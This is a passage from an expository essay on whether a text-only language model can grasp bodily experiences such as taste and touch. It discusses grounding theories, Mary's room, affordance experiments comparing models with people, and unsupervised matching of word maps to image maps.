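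Real text works similarly for at least some subjects. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so March and May behave much like August and October. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing. They then proved that a simple embedding model trained on such statistics must place the months on a closed loop. The two largest coordinates of month number *m* are proportional to

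cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12),

which are the coordinates of the hours on a clock face. Smaller coordinates repeat two or more times a year and add ripples to the circle. The predictions closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The embeddings of the months (excluding May, which has other uses) still formed a circle in calendar order, because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

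This matters for bodily goods because people seldom write down comparisons between sensations. If texture affects the words around it as widely as the seasons do, a learner doesn't need those comparisons. Karkada and colleagues expect their account to extend to colour and temperature, which vary continuously. It is less clear how the account would apply to a hug, which can't be placed on a single scale.

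Text can also convey more complicated shapes than lines and circles. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven models unfinished sentences such as "star atlases place Orion close to", using 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, they could read an object's position on the sphere of the sky from the internal states, using a probe fitted to the other objects. The median error was 12 to 21 degrees at best, about the size of a constellation. But astronomers publish the coordinates of stars, and the models reproduce these much more accurately when asked. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether co-occurrence explains the sphere.

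### Søgaard's radio and the statistician octopus

None of this connects the word "silky" to actual silk, but Søgaard argues that such reference is probably also learnable from raw text. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, his argument depends on patterns of co-occurrence being stable across languages and across media such as text and images.

His thought experiment is a radio that learns colour words from talk programmes. From their contexts it learns that "violet" is close to "purple" and that "yellow" is some way from "turquoise", until its map of colour words has nearly the same shape as human colour perception. The radio also has a single-pixel camera, which gives it a second map, of the colours themselves. If the two maps have the same shape, the radio can align them and find out which colour is "yellow" without being told.

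Ramidi and Scharp make the same reply on behalf of Bender and Koller's octopus, which they call the "statistician octopus". With a camera, it could compute embeddings for its pictures and try many ways of mapping them onto the islanders' words. Once it found a mapping that fitted, it could produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. Whether such matching works in practice is an empirical question.

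However, an octopus with a camera is no longer a text-only learner. The reply shows that text might supply one of the two maps, which is more than Bender and Koller allow, but the other still has to come from a sensor. A camera can supply it for colour, but for taste the octopus would need something like a tongue.

Ramidi and Scharp also make a stronger claim, which does not depend on images. They suggest that a model's words have meaning because their patterns of co-occurrence match patterns in the world, and because the world caused those patterns in the right way. By "the world" they mean the world as people experience it, so they reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which they take to claim that models are converging on the fundamental structure of reality. They point out that the embedding of "dragon" is close to those of "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese,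 although there are no dragons. They also use an experiment that John Locke suggested. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. "Hot" and "cold" therefore partly describe how things feel to people. If word patterns reflect human experience in this way, they are a poor source of fundamental physics but could help a text-only learner represent bodily sensations such as the warmth of a bath.

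### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a different argument for reference. In their view, an internal state that refers to something must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain. It must also have survived some process of selection, such as evolution or training, because it carries that information.

Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, so information alone isn't enough for representation. Selection adds the possibility of error, which smoke lacks. Some cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is in error.

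Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people know about enriched uranium, and treat a language model as one more link in the chain of testimony.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Suppose a model answers that newborns dislike being held, and human raters give the answer a low score because it is false. Training then favours internal states that improve the answers by carrying information about newborns. If one of these states later produces a false answer, it has misrepresented newborns, as the brain cell misrepresented an edge. They make a more tentative case for models trained only to predict text. Their best example is a model that learns to track the positions of the pieces in a board game by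 learning to predict the moves.

They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. To support this, they imagine scientists fitting millions of babies with a sensorigraph, an implant that records all of a person's sensations and movements. The scientists later train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would know far more than a text-only learner about what happens when two people hug. But it too would only be predicting the next item in a record produced by humans, so the recordings alone wouldn't determine whether its states referred to hugs.

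The reliance on fine-tuning has two weaknesses. First, Schüle thinks fine-tuning mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were, and he points out that early GPT models showed similar abilities without it. Second, human ratings arguably give a model more than text, so only the tentative argument remains for a strictly text-only learner.

It is also unclear what such a state would refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or entirely alien to human concepts. A state that is active in sentences about hugs might stand for hugs, or for the occasions when writers tend to mention them. The second possibility would explain why a model might describe hugs as happening mainly at airports.

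### Borrowed words and pooled experience

A simpler view is that a learner can refer to things just by using words as its community does. Putnam's example is a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches but can still refer to each. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this view to language models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, people can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano or the Andromeda galaxy because their community has a history of using those names, and models trained on the community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way.

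They imagine a man called Luke who reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and repeats it. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. But Luke has still said something false about Peano, because he only needed a connection to the chain of speakers that leads back to Peano.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that the history of a word doesn't generally explain why it refers to what it does. If he is right, tracing the history of a model's words isn't enough to show that they refer.

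Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, this kind of reference requires little knowledge of the thing referred to. Luke refers to Peano despite being wrong about him, and a model could likewise refer to hugs but be wrong about who wants one. Someone who relies on an assistant to plan a visit to a grieving friend needs it to get such relations right as well.

Communities are also less uniform than the argument implies. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that the others shared their meaning. People may well differ about "comfort" or "closeness" too, so it isn't obvious whose concept a model would learn.

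The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi and his colleagues see an advantage in learning from many people. By Xie and Alanwar's summary, the group holds that a language model approximates a "collective world model" that a community encodes in its communication. People can compare their sensations only by describing them, so language combines what many people have learned through their bodies. One person has given birth, another has lost the sense of smell, and a third has danced professionally for twenty years. No one has done everything that people have written about, so a text-only learner may cover a wider range of experience than any individual.

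The pool of text contains only what people managed to put into words and thought worth writing down, so it could include a lot about childbirth and little about the feel of a familiar chair. It also mixes accounts from people who love being hugged with accounts from people who hate it, and a learner has to keep them apart to be useful to either group.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty for all these views in 1928. Bertrand Russell had proposed that people know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that this would mean knowing almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things can have any structure.

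Matching structure is not enough for reference, because any five objects can be given the structure of the five texture words. Suppose we pair each word with an object from a kitchen drawer: "silky" with a spoon, "smooth" with a cork, and the other three with a candle, a key and a battery. If we define the distance between two objects as the distance between their words, the spoon and the cork are 1.75 apart, and the objects have exactly the same structure as the words. This works for all 5! = 120 ways of pairing the words with the objects. If matching structure were enough for reference, "silky" would refer to the spoon as much as to the feel of silk.

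One reply is that only some relations count. "Drawer distance" is a list of numbers copied from the words, and nothing about a spoon and a cork makes the distance between them 1.75. How similar silk and polished stone feel to the fingers is a real relation, which would exist even if nobody had written about it. If a pairing has to preserve felt similarity, nearly all of the 120 pairings fail.

But something has to make the word map about felt similarity. Explaining this to the learner in words would only add more words to the map. The best answer is that felt similarity, unlike the contents of the drawer, shaped the counts. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on causes, so it gives up the claim that relations are enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and hold that matching structure can contribute to reference only together with causes and a history of selection. The objection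 is weaker against conceptual role theorists, because they don't think every meaningful word needs a referent.

The other reply is that more than one pairing can fit even when felt similarity is the relation that counts. In the texture example, two fit. One is correct, and the other swaps "silky" with "jagged" and "smooth" with "rough", which leaves every distance in the table unchanged. A learner with only those distances couldn't tell the rough end from the smooth end. The months form a circle, whose symmetry makes it easy to learn but allows even more pairings. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle fit onto themselves in 24 ways, by rotating them or flipping them over, so a learner couldn't tell which month is January from the relations among the months alone.

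An irregular structure can be matched to another in fewer ways, and human colour space is irregular. The most vivid yellow is light, whereas the most vivid blue is fairly dark. When yellow gets darker, people soon call it brown or olive, but dark blue is still blue. If yellow and blue were swapped, the rest of the space would no longer fit. Søgaard's radio relies on this irregularity, since it couldn't match its two maps if the colours were evenly spaced on a sphere. Text-trained models recover some of the shape of colour space, although how much has to be measured.

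More words can also break a symmetry. "Splinter" and "graze" probably occur more often near "rough" than near "silky", and a learner that has connected those words to injury can tell which end of the texture scale is which. Taste could be more difficult. If people judged sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami (the savoury taste of broth) to be equally different from each other, all 120 ways of pairing the five words with the five tastes would fit those judgments. The learner would have to rely on connections to other things, such as lemons, seawater and the faces babies make.

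With enough of these connections, only one pairing might be left, and the learner would then correctly associate "sour" with lemons and not with honey. Whether it would know what sour is depends on whether there is more to a taste than its relations to other things.

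## The argument that experience supplies what words leave out

Most people would say that there is more to sourness than its relations to other tastes, because they have bitten into a lemon. Proponents of the middle position in the debate start from this intuition. They accept that a text-only learner can pick up the relations among words from text in great detail, but they hold that readers supply the rest from what they have felt, tasted and done. On this view, someone who reads "she bit into the lemon" supplies the sourness from having tasted lemons, because the words don't convey it.

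### Re-enacting experience

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed an influential version of this idea in his 1999 theory of perceptual symbols. *Computational Grounded Cognition* summarizes the theory as holding that retrieving a concept partly re-enacts the experiences through which a person acquired it. Someone who thinks of a lemon re-runs a faint version of seeing the yellow, feeling the waxy skin and tasting the juice. Theories of this kind are called grounded cognition. If they are right, a text-only learner has no such experiences to re-enact.

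Some evidence from the brain fits the theory. Xie and Alanwar cite a finding that reading "kick", "pick" or "lick" activates the part of the motor cortex that controls the leg, the hand or the face. This activity might be part of understanding the word, or only a result of having understood it.

The behavioural evidence has weakened. One prediction was that reading about handing Andy a pizza would prime readers to make the same movement. But Hambric, Sides and colleagues (2026) report that attempts to replicate this effect have failed, including large ones that several laboratories ran together.

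The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, also distinguishes two versions of the theory, strong and weak concept empiricism. In the strong version, sensory experience or representation is part of every concept, even "two", while in the weak version it is part of only some, such as "red". Chalmers thinks the evidence on people supports the weak version. The middle position needs only that version, because "sour" and "cuddle" are much better candidates for sensory concepts than "two" is.

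### The newspaper and the matchbook

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) compared people with latent semantic analysis (LSA), a text-only learner of the time. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of tens of thousands of passages and compresses the counts into a vector of a few hundred numbers per word. It represents a sentence as the average of its words' vectors. It compares two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

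In one of the 18 scenarios, Mike is freezing as he walks into a brisk wind. He needs to cover his face but can't afford a scarf, so he goes into a shop and buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski-mask. Twenty-four students rated how sensible each version was, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The averages for all 18 scenarios, from the students who gave these ratings first, were:

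| Object | LSA: sentence and setting | LSA: object and purpose | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| unusual but usable (newspaper) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.3 |
| useless (matchbook) | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| usual (ski-mask) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.1 |

LSA couldn't distinguish the newspaper from the matchbook, but people did so easily. Glenberg and Robertson explain this with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an object makes possible for a particular body. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. They argue that readers connect "newspaper" to a real or remembered newspaper, notice that it is big and floppy enough to cover a face, and check whether this fits what Mike needs. The students' ratings of how easily they could picture each scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with their ratings of how sensible it was. The LSA scores didn't predict the differences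 in either rating.

The experiment is good evidence that people use something LSA lacks, but weak evidence that text lacks it, because Glenberg and Robertson chose the sentences so that LSA would score them alike. LSA is also a crude way to represent text. It averages word vectors, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same representation.

One of their own examples suggests that words can supply much of what experience would. It makes no sense for Erik to dry his feet with his glasses, unless he is clowning around in a giant pair carved out of sponge. That short description makes the sentence sensible to anyone who knows that sponges soak up water, a fact people have written down many times.

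### Whether later models still fail

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the same 18 scenarios to three newer text-trained models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3). They measured each model's surprisal at the object, which is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, like the penalty in training. GPT-3's surprisal was higher for useless objects than for usable ones, but BERT's and RoBERTa's was not.

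This was a success for a text-only learner on items designed to defeat one. But GPT-3's surprisal explained only 13% of the variation in new ratings from 123 people, whereas knowing whether the object was usable explained 34%. Glenberg remained unpersuaded. *It takes a body to understand the world*, which he co-wrote for The Conversation, argues that a model without arms and hands can fake such knowledge only if it has come across something similar online.

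That explanation has become harder to defend. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) reports results on 20 new puzzles of the same sort, each with four objects to choose from. People got 88% right, GPT-3.5 got 47%, and GPT-4o got 86% when prompted to evaluate each object before choosing. In an earlier round, GPT-4o always chose a wig to sweep the floor, comparing the hair to a broom's bristles, while GPT-3.5 never did, on the grounds that a wig is not a cleaning tool.

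GPT-4o had also learned from images, so this result is not clear evidence about text-only learners. But images don't seem to explain every success. When photographs replaced the objects' names, GPT-4o did about as well as before, while Claude 3.5 fell from 75% to 47%.

In one puzzle, the task was to choose a substitute for a kitchen knife to cut a cucumber into cubes. Most people chose the ruler. Both GPT models rejected it as too blunt and tended to choose a vegetable peeler. Nearly everything written about rulers concerns measuring, but someone who has pushed a thin, hard edge through soft food knows that the edge needn't be sharp. The middle position predicts this kind of gap, but this is one puzzle out of 20.

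Models show more gaps on harder tests. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models thousands of tasks, such as opening a sealed box without a knife. The models often picked a plausible object, such as a key, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and the property that makes it work. Making models larger soon stopped helping. However, the answer key came from an automated process that used a language model, so some parts marked wrong may be reasonable alternatives.

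Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found a cruder failure in 35 models that had not been trained as assistants. At least half the time in the hardest comparison, the models gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer". The link between "brake" and cars outweighed the fact that brakes can't issue tickets. Knowing that fact doesn't require a body, and an assistant could surely state it if asked. The result shows that sentence probabilities are a poor guide to what a model can work out, so GPT-3's surprisal may have understated what the model had learned about newspapers and matchbooks.

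Adding pictures doesn't remove the difficulty either. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, showed 40 photographs of everyday places to 18 models that accept images, and collected descriptions of the same places from more than 2,000 people. Some questions were about objects. Others asked what the place would smell like, where a tired person might sit, or how to guide a blind person through it. They scored each set of answers as

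(*d* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*),

where *d* is the distance between the model's answers and people's answers, *L* is the typical distance between one person and the others, and *U* is the distance to descriptions of a different photograph. A score of 0 means that the model's answers could pass for a person's, and a score of 1 means that it might as well have been looking at another picture.

Models scored about 0.18 worse on questions about possible actions than on the rest, and newer models did no better on them. Newer models did improve on questions about sounds, smells and temperature. Rosenberg and colleagues found that image captions seldom describe what someone could do in a place, which is another example of reporting bias. Their score measures resemblance to people's answers, however, so a model could score worse for recommending a good place to sit that no person had mentioned.

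These studies don't support the claim that word statistics can't capture affordances. Text-trained models now solve many puzzles like the newspaper one, and *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* reports tentative evidence that language models, like people, separate objects small enough to handle from larger ones. The models' remaining errors tend to involve fine physical details that people learn by handling things and have little reason to write down.

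### The codebook and the width of the channel

Xie and Alanwar treat words as indices into a codebook whose content the receiver already holds. This account explains why writers can leave so much out. The word "car" takes a few bytes, whereas a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The word works because the listener already has a car in mind, though not quite the same one as the speaker's. Xie and Alanwar give the example of a parlour game in which one player describes a picture and another draws it without seeing it. The drawing never matches the picture, but a third player can usually tell what it shows. The second player can draw it only because they already know what things look like.

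The numbers in this account are reliable only to about a factor of ten. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of the 17 languages researchers have measured, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. All the senses together take in about 10⁹ bits per second. Touch takes in about 10⁶, smell 10⁵ and taste 10³, according to an estimate from the 1980s, and nobody has produced a modern figure for touch. During a ten-second hug, the skin therefore delivers about 10 million bits, while someone describing it aloud could convey about 390.

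Xie and Alanwar use these rates to explain why language compresses so heavily. It is tempting to go further and conclude that text is too narrow a channel to teach anyone about bodily life. But a low rate limits one sentence and not a whole library. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute and take in 28 to 45 bits a second, which works out at roughly 10 bits a word. A trillion words therefore contain about 10¹³ bits, and each channel would need the following time to deliver that much:

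| Channel | Bits per second | Time to deliver 10¹³ bits |
|---|---|---|
| all senses | 10⁹ | under 3 hours |
| touch | 10⁶ | about 4 months |
| smell | 10⁵ | about 3 years |
| taste | 10³ | about 320 years |
| speech | 39 | about 8,000 years |

The senses supply far more raw data than text does. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest training sets contain in text.

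Most of those bits, though, are unrelated to what anyone values. During a hug, nerves in the skin also carry signals about socks, a waistband and the floor. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that people consciously process at most about 40 bits per second and that their behaviour expresses only about 10. If people consciously notice what they enjoy about a hug, that part may be small enough to describe. Movement is a possible exception. Some neuroscientists object that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of the body. A dancer's balance may therefore involve far more information than she could put into words, even if she could describe why she loves dancing.

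Taste is a difficult case for arguments that rely on the greater bandwidth of experience. A trillion words contain as many bits as several lifetimes of tasting, and even if only one word in a hundred were about food, those words would match three years of continuous eating. Yet nobody expects to learn how a mango tastes by reading about mangoes, however much they read.

Vocabulary also limits what text can convey, separately from bandwidth. Smell is the hardest sense to put into words in most of the 20 languages that one study compared. English speakers mostly name the source, as in "it smells like bananas". But speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and name smells as consistently as colours. A learner trained on English text therefore learns less about how smells differ than English speakers can learn by smelling them.

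The problem with text can't just be that it holds too little information. Suppose someone wore a suit with a million pressure sensors while their mother hugged them, and the suit printed every reading. The printout would be text, and it would record nearly all of the pressure on their skin, but reading it would feel nothing like a hug. If something is still missing, more data of the same kind won't supply it.

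### Mary and the mango

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the classic argument that words leave something out. In 1982 he imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Jackson thought that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns something new, which is what it is like to see red. He concluded that the physical facts were not all the facts. He later rejected that conclusion, but one can accept that Mary learns something without deciding whether the conclusion is right.

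The argument works equally well for taste. Imagine a food scientist who has lived since birth on a flavourless liquid. She knows which receptors a ripe mango activates. She has read every novel in which someone eats one, and she can place its taste between peach and pineapple as reliably as a greengrocer. When she finally eats a mango, she seems to find out what the novelists were writing about, although her judgements of how tastes compare may not change at all.

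A text-only learner is in a worse position than either woman because it has no related experience to build on. Mary has seen black, white and grey, and the food scientist knows hunger, warmth and the feeling of swallowing. The learner can't even imagine a mango as a sweeter version of another food, because it has never eaten anything.

The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis answered Jackson with the ability hypothesis. They agreed that Mary gains something, but argued that she gains abilities, chiefly to recognise, remember and imagine red, rather than knowledge of a new fact. Similarly, someone who has learned every fact about cycling from books can still fall off a bicycle. After tasting mango, the food scientist can pick it out with her eyes shut or imagine it with chilli.

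This reply suits defenders of text-only learners, because it means that the learner may have all the facts about taste. But it seems possible to know what an experience is like without having these abilities. A guest at a wine tasting may know exactly what the fourth glass is like while drinking it, but fail to recognise it ten minutes later. And according to Xie and Alanwar, about 2% of people report having no visual imagery. They can't picture red, but they seem to know what it looks like when they are looking at it.

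Even if the hypothesis is right, missing abilities can matter. A cook who tastes a sauce and adds lemon is using an ability that a text-only learner lacks. The learner has to rely on descriptions, and it may often succeed because thousands of cooks have written down what they added and why, but it can't taste the particular sauce being made.

### Choosing something one has never tried

The philosopher L. A. Paul connects Mary's situation to value. The standard theory of rational choice tells people to choose the act with the highest expected utility,

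EU = Σ *P*(*o*) × *U*(*o*),

which multiplies the value *U* of each possible outcome *o* by its probability *P* and adds up the results. Paul argues that for some experiences people can't fill in *U*, because the value depends on what the experience is like and they can't know that until they have had it. Her examples include tasting durian, a fruit famous for its smell, and having a child. Having a child may also change what the parent wants, so the person who chooses and the person who lives with the result may not agree about its value. She calls such experiences transformative.

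An obvious reply is that someone who has never tasted durian can ask people who have. Suppose that 60 in 100 first-time tasters enjoy it and rate it +5, while the other 40 hate it and rate it −3. The expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so a person with no other information should try some. The calculation doesn't require knowing what durian tastes like. Paul answers that people who decide by such statistics are no longer choosing by their own view of what their lives should be like. That worry is serious when the choice is whether to have a child, but much less so when it is whether to try a fruit.

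The problem also looks different for an assistant, because it chooses on behalf of other people. A woman who has eaten durian for years knows what it is worth to her and can tell the assistant. If she has never tried it, neither she nor the assistant can know what it will be like for her, though the assistant may be better informed because it has read many first-time tasters' accounts. Paul's argument therefore gives little reason to think that a text-only learner is worse at valuing an experience than a person who has never had it.

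### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Some critics go further and argue that a system without senses can't think at all. Chalmers argues against this by asking whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any sensory capacity. He starts from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in the air, seeing nothing and with his limbs apart so they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence.

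Chalmers argues that a being that thinks only about arithmetic, with no senses and no imagery, seems conceivable. He holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference, such as a discovery that all thinking involves some hidden process that requires senses. He considers several things that might defeat it, including strong concept empiricism, and finds none convincing. He admits that the argument is quick and far from conclusive.

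He then adds language to get a "pure thinker/talker", which resembles a text-only learner more closely. Such a being could think about Barack Obama by picking up his name from other speakers, as Luke did with Peano, and could learn science and history from their testimony, at least in structural terms.

This is a strong defence of text-only learners in general, but it does not extend to bodily goods. Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker/talker would grasp "red" only as Mary does in her room, by relying on other speakers. He says much the same of other sensory concepts and of bodily actions, including walking and dancing, which he thinks a being without senses could not fully grasp. So he agrees with the middle position about the concepts that matter most here, but disagrees with people who generalise from "red" to all other concepts.

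### Looking after a pleasure one doesn't share

Even if a text-only learner has no idea what durian tastes like, it may still judge correctly what durian is worth to someone. For example, a daughter who can't stand the smell might look after a father who has eaten durian every Sunday since he was a boy. She knows that frozen durian is a poor substitute, that durian sweets are no substitute at all, and that he would give up television before durian. With that knowledge, she can make sure he keeps having it on Sundays.

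Everything she knows here is a comparison, such as that people value one thing more than another or accept one in place of another. Comparisons are relations, and the middle position holds that text carries relations, so it implies that words can convey much of how people value things. Mary's case supports this. Jackson stipulates that she knows every physical fact before she leaves the room, which would include what people do to get a good view of a sunset. Seeing red may teach her what they enjoy, but it can't correct her predictions of what they will choose, because those were already right. Experiencing a good may therefore matter a great deal for knowing what it is like but much less for respecting it.

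Defenders of experience can fairly reply that the daughter isn't starting from nothing. She has favourite foods, so when her father says he loves durian, she knows roughly how much he likes it. "Delicious" is an index too, and its content is pleasure. Every human who looks after a good they don't enjoy themselves has enjoyed something else, so these cases can't show that a learner with no pleasures at all could do the same.

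Such a learner can also judge how strongly people value a good from what they write about doing or giving up for it, such as driving two hours for a bowl of soup or turning down a job to stay near their grandchildren. The learner can use these sacrifices to compare different goods without having felt any of them. But people also exaggerate, as when they write that they would die for a coffee. And because hugs are free and usually easy to get, people leave fewer such records of how much they value a hug.

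New situations are harder. Suppose the father can no longer swallow solid food. Would he still enjoy puréed durian, or did he love the texture, or opening the fruit at the table with his brother? A person can imagine each possibility, much as Glenberg and Robertson's students pictured Mike with a newspaper round his face. A text-only learner could ask him, but otherwise it has to infer the answer from what others have written about purées, old age and brothers. The affordance studies suggest that it would often infer correctly and occasionally make a mistake like the one about the ruler.

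A learner may also have the right information and not use it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into types. The models gave more word associations than people do and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. Across the words, no model's mix of answers correlated with people's at more than 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. But when the models were asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch or taste, the best one reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people.

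Those words were abstract, so the result may not carry over to fruit. If it does, asking a model what matters to the father would be a poor way to predict how it will plan his week. The model might rate his Sunday durian as very important when asked, but still leave it off the shopping list because it is expensive and out of season.

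## Whether word relations can be matched to the world without labels

Søgaard proposed that the radio could learn what colour words refer to by aligning its map of words with a map from a camera, without any labels. Researchers have now tried this with real models, mostly using photographs. Bender and Koller had described a similar set-up, in which a model is given English text and unlabelled photographs, and they expected the model to fail.

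Matching words to pictures without labels is probably the fairest test of the view that relations between words are enough to link them to the world. The test is whether the correct pairing of words with pictures fits better than any other pairing. Newman's objection, that any large enough set of things can be given any structure, has less force here because a learner with a camera can't choose how similar its pictures are to one another.

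### How blind matching works

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, start with several groups of photographs and the same number of words. Let *X*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the distance between groups *i* and *j* in an image model, and *Y*<sub>*kl*</sub> the distance between words *k* and *l* in a text model. A pairing π gives group *i* the word π(*i*). They look for the pairing that minimises

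Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> (*X*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *Y*<sub>π(*i*)π(*j*)</sub>)²,

which is the total mismatch between the two sets of distances.

This example uses invented distances between three words, "lemon", "orange" and "teapot", and between three groups of photographs, A, B and C. In the text map, "lemon" is 2 from "orange" and 7 from "teapot", and "orange" is 9 from "teapot". "Lemon" is closer to "teapot" than "orange" is because people put lemon in their tea. Among the photographs, A is 8 from B and 3 from C, and B is 6 from C. There are six possible ways to pair the words with the groups.

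| A | B | C | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | teapot | lemon | 3 |
| lemon | teapot | orange | 11 |
| teapot | orange | lemon | 33 |
| teapot | lemon | orange | 53 |
| lemon | orange | teapot | 61 |
| orange | lemon | teapot | 73 |

The total in the top row is (8 − 9)² + (3 − 2)² + (6 − 7)² = 3. (The formula counts every pair twice, which doubles every total but doesn't change which matching ranks first.) The second-ranked matching also puts the teapot in group B but swaps the fruits, so the learner should be more confident about the teapot than about the lemon.

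Now suppose nobody put lemon in tea. Both fruit words are then 8 from "teapot", and groups A and C are both 8 from B, so the two best pairings have the same mismatch of 1. The learner can still find the teapots, but it can't work out from the maps which fruit is which, just as it couldn't distinguish the two ends of the texture scale.

### Ten groups of photographs

The main experiments use ten groups, including cats, dogs, ships and lorries, which is few enough for a computer to check every possible pairing. A random pairing gets one of the ten groups right on average, or 10%.

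Schnaus and colleagues tried 32 image models and 27 text models. The most relevant image model is DINOv2, which learned from pictures with no text at all. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the best version of DINOv2 reached 80% with a text model called all-mpnet-base-v2. On CINIC-10, which has sharper photographs of the same ten kinds of thing, it reached 100% with a text model called All-Roberta-large-v1. Most other combinations beat chance too, but the results varied a lot. These are the CIFAR-10 figures for three large image models:

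| Image model | Trained on | all-mpnet-base-v2 | All-Roberta-large-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | pictures only | 69.5% | 100% |
| DeiT | pictures with category labels | 28.5% | 59% |
| CLIP | pictures with captions | 20.5% | 47% |

The search found the best-fitting pairing every time, so it did not cause the low figures. For CLIP and all-mpnet-base-v2, the best-fitting pairing was wrong for about eight of the ten groups. Every combination of models has a best-fitting pairing, correct or not, so a learner without labels could not tell that it had one of the bad combinations.

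People had also done part of the work by sorting the photographs into ten groups that match ten English nouns. To remove this help, Schnaus and colleagues had a program sort the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters by similarity, then matched the clusters to the words. The resulting classifier got 51.1% of pictures right at best, which is striking because it used no labels at any stage. With DeiT it got 45.4% right, and would have got 84.6% if every cluster had received its correct name, so naming the clusters caused more errors than sorting the pictures did. Bender and Koller's test, counting the jumping dogs in a photograph, is much harder.

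Some of the shared structure may be fairly superficial. In a separate check on captioned photographs, Schnaus and colleagues gradually shuffled the correct pairs and found that the fit got steadily worse, as expected if the two maps are alike. But the same happened with untrained image models and even raw pixel values. They suggest that pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green behind farm animals.

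The matching was also less blind than its name implies. Both text models come from the Sentence Transformers library, and according to its *Pretrained Models* page, this family was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. According to ATYUN's *all roberta large v1* page, 828,395 of the pairs for that model were image captions. These are less than 0.1% of the total, and captions are still text, so the model remains a text-only learner in the strict sense. However, if training pairs captions of the same photograph, then photographs have influenced which sentences the model places close together. Repeating the test with captions removed from the training data would show how much this matters.

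Accuracy falls as the number of categories grows. Schnaus and colleagues took subsets of two collections with 100 categories each, using the correct pairing to pick categories on which the two models already agreed, which a learner without labels couldn't do. Many of these favourable subsets could be matched well up to about 40 categories, and less well beyond that. They could confirm that their search had found the best pairing only up to about that size, so the search itself may have caused some of the failures on larger subsets.

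### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested matching without labels on a much finer scale. They had ratings of how different two colours look, for pairs drawn from 93 colours, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, naming each colour by its hex code, the six-character code that web pages use.

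Their method, optimal transport, lets a colour be split among several candidates. If Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> is the share of colour *i* that goes to colour *k*, and *D* and *D*′ are the two sets of distances, the method minimises

Σ<sub>*i*,*j*,*k*,*l*</sub> (*D*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *D*′<sub>*kl*</sub>)² Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> Γ<sub>*jl*</sub>.

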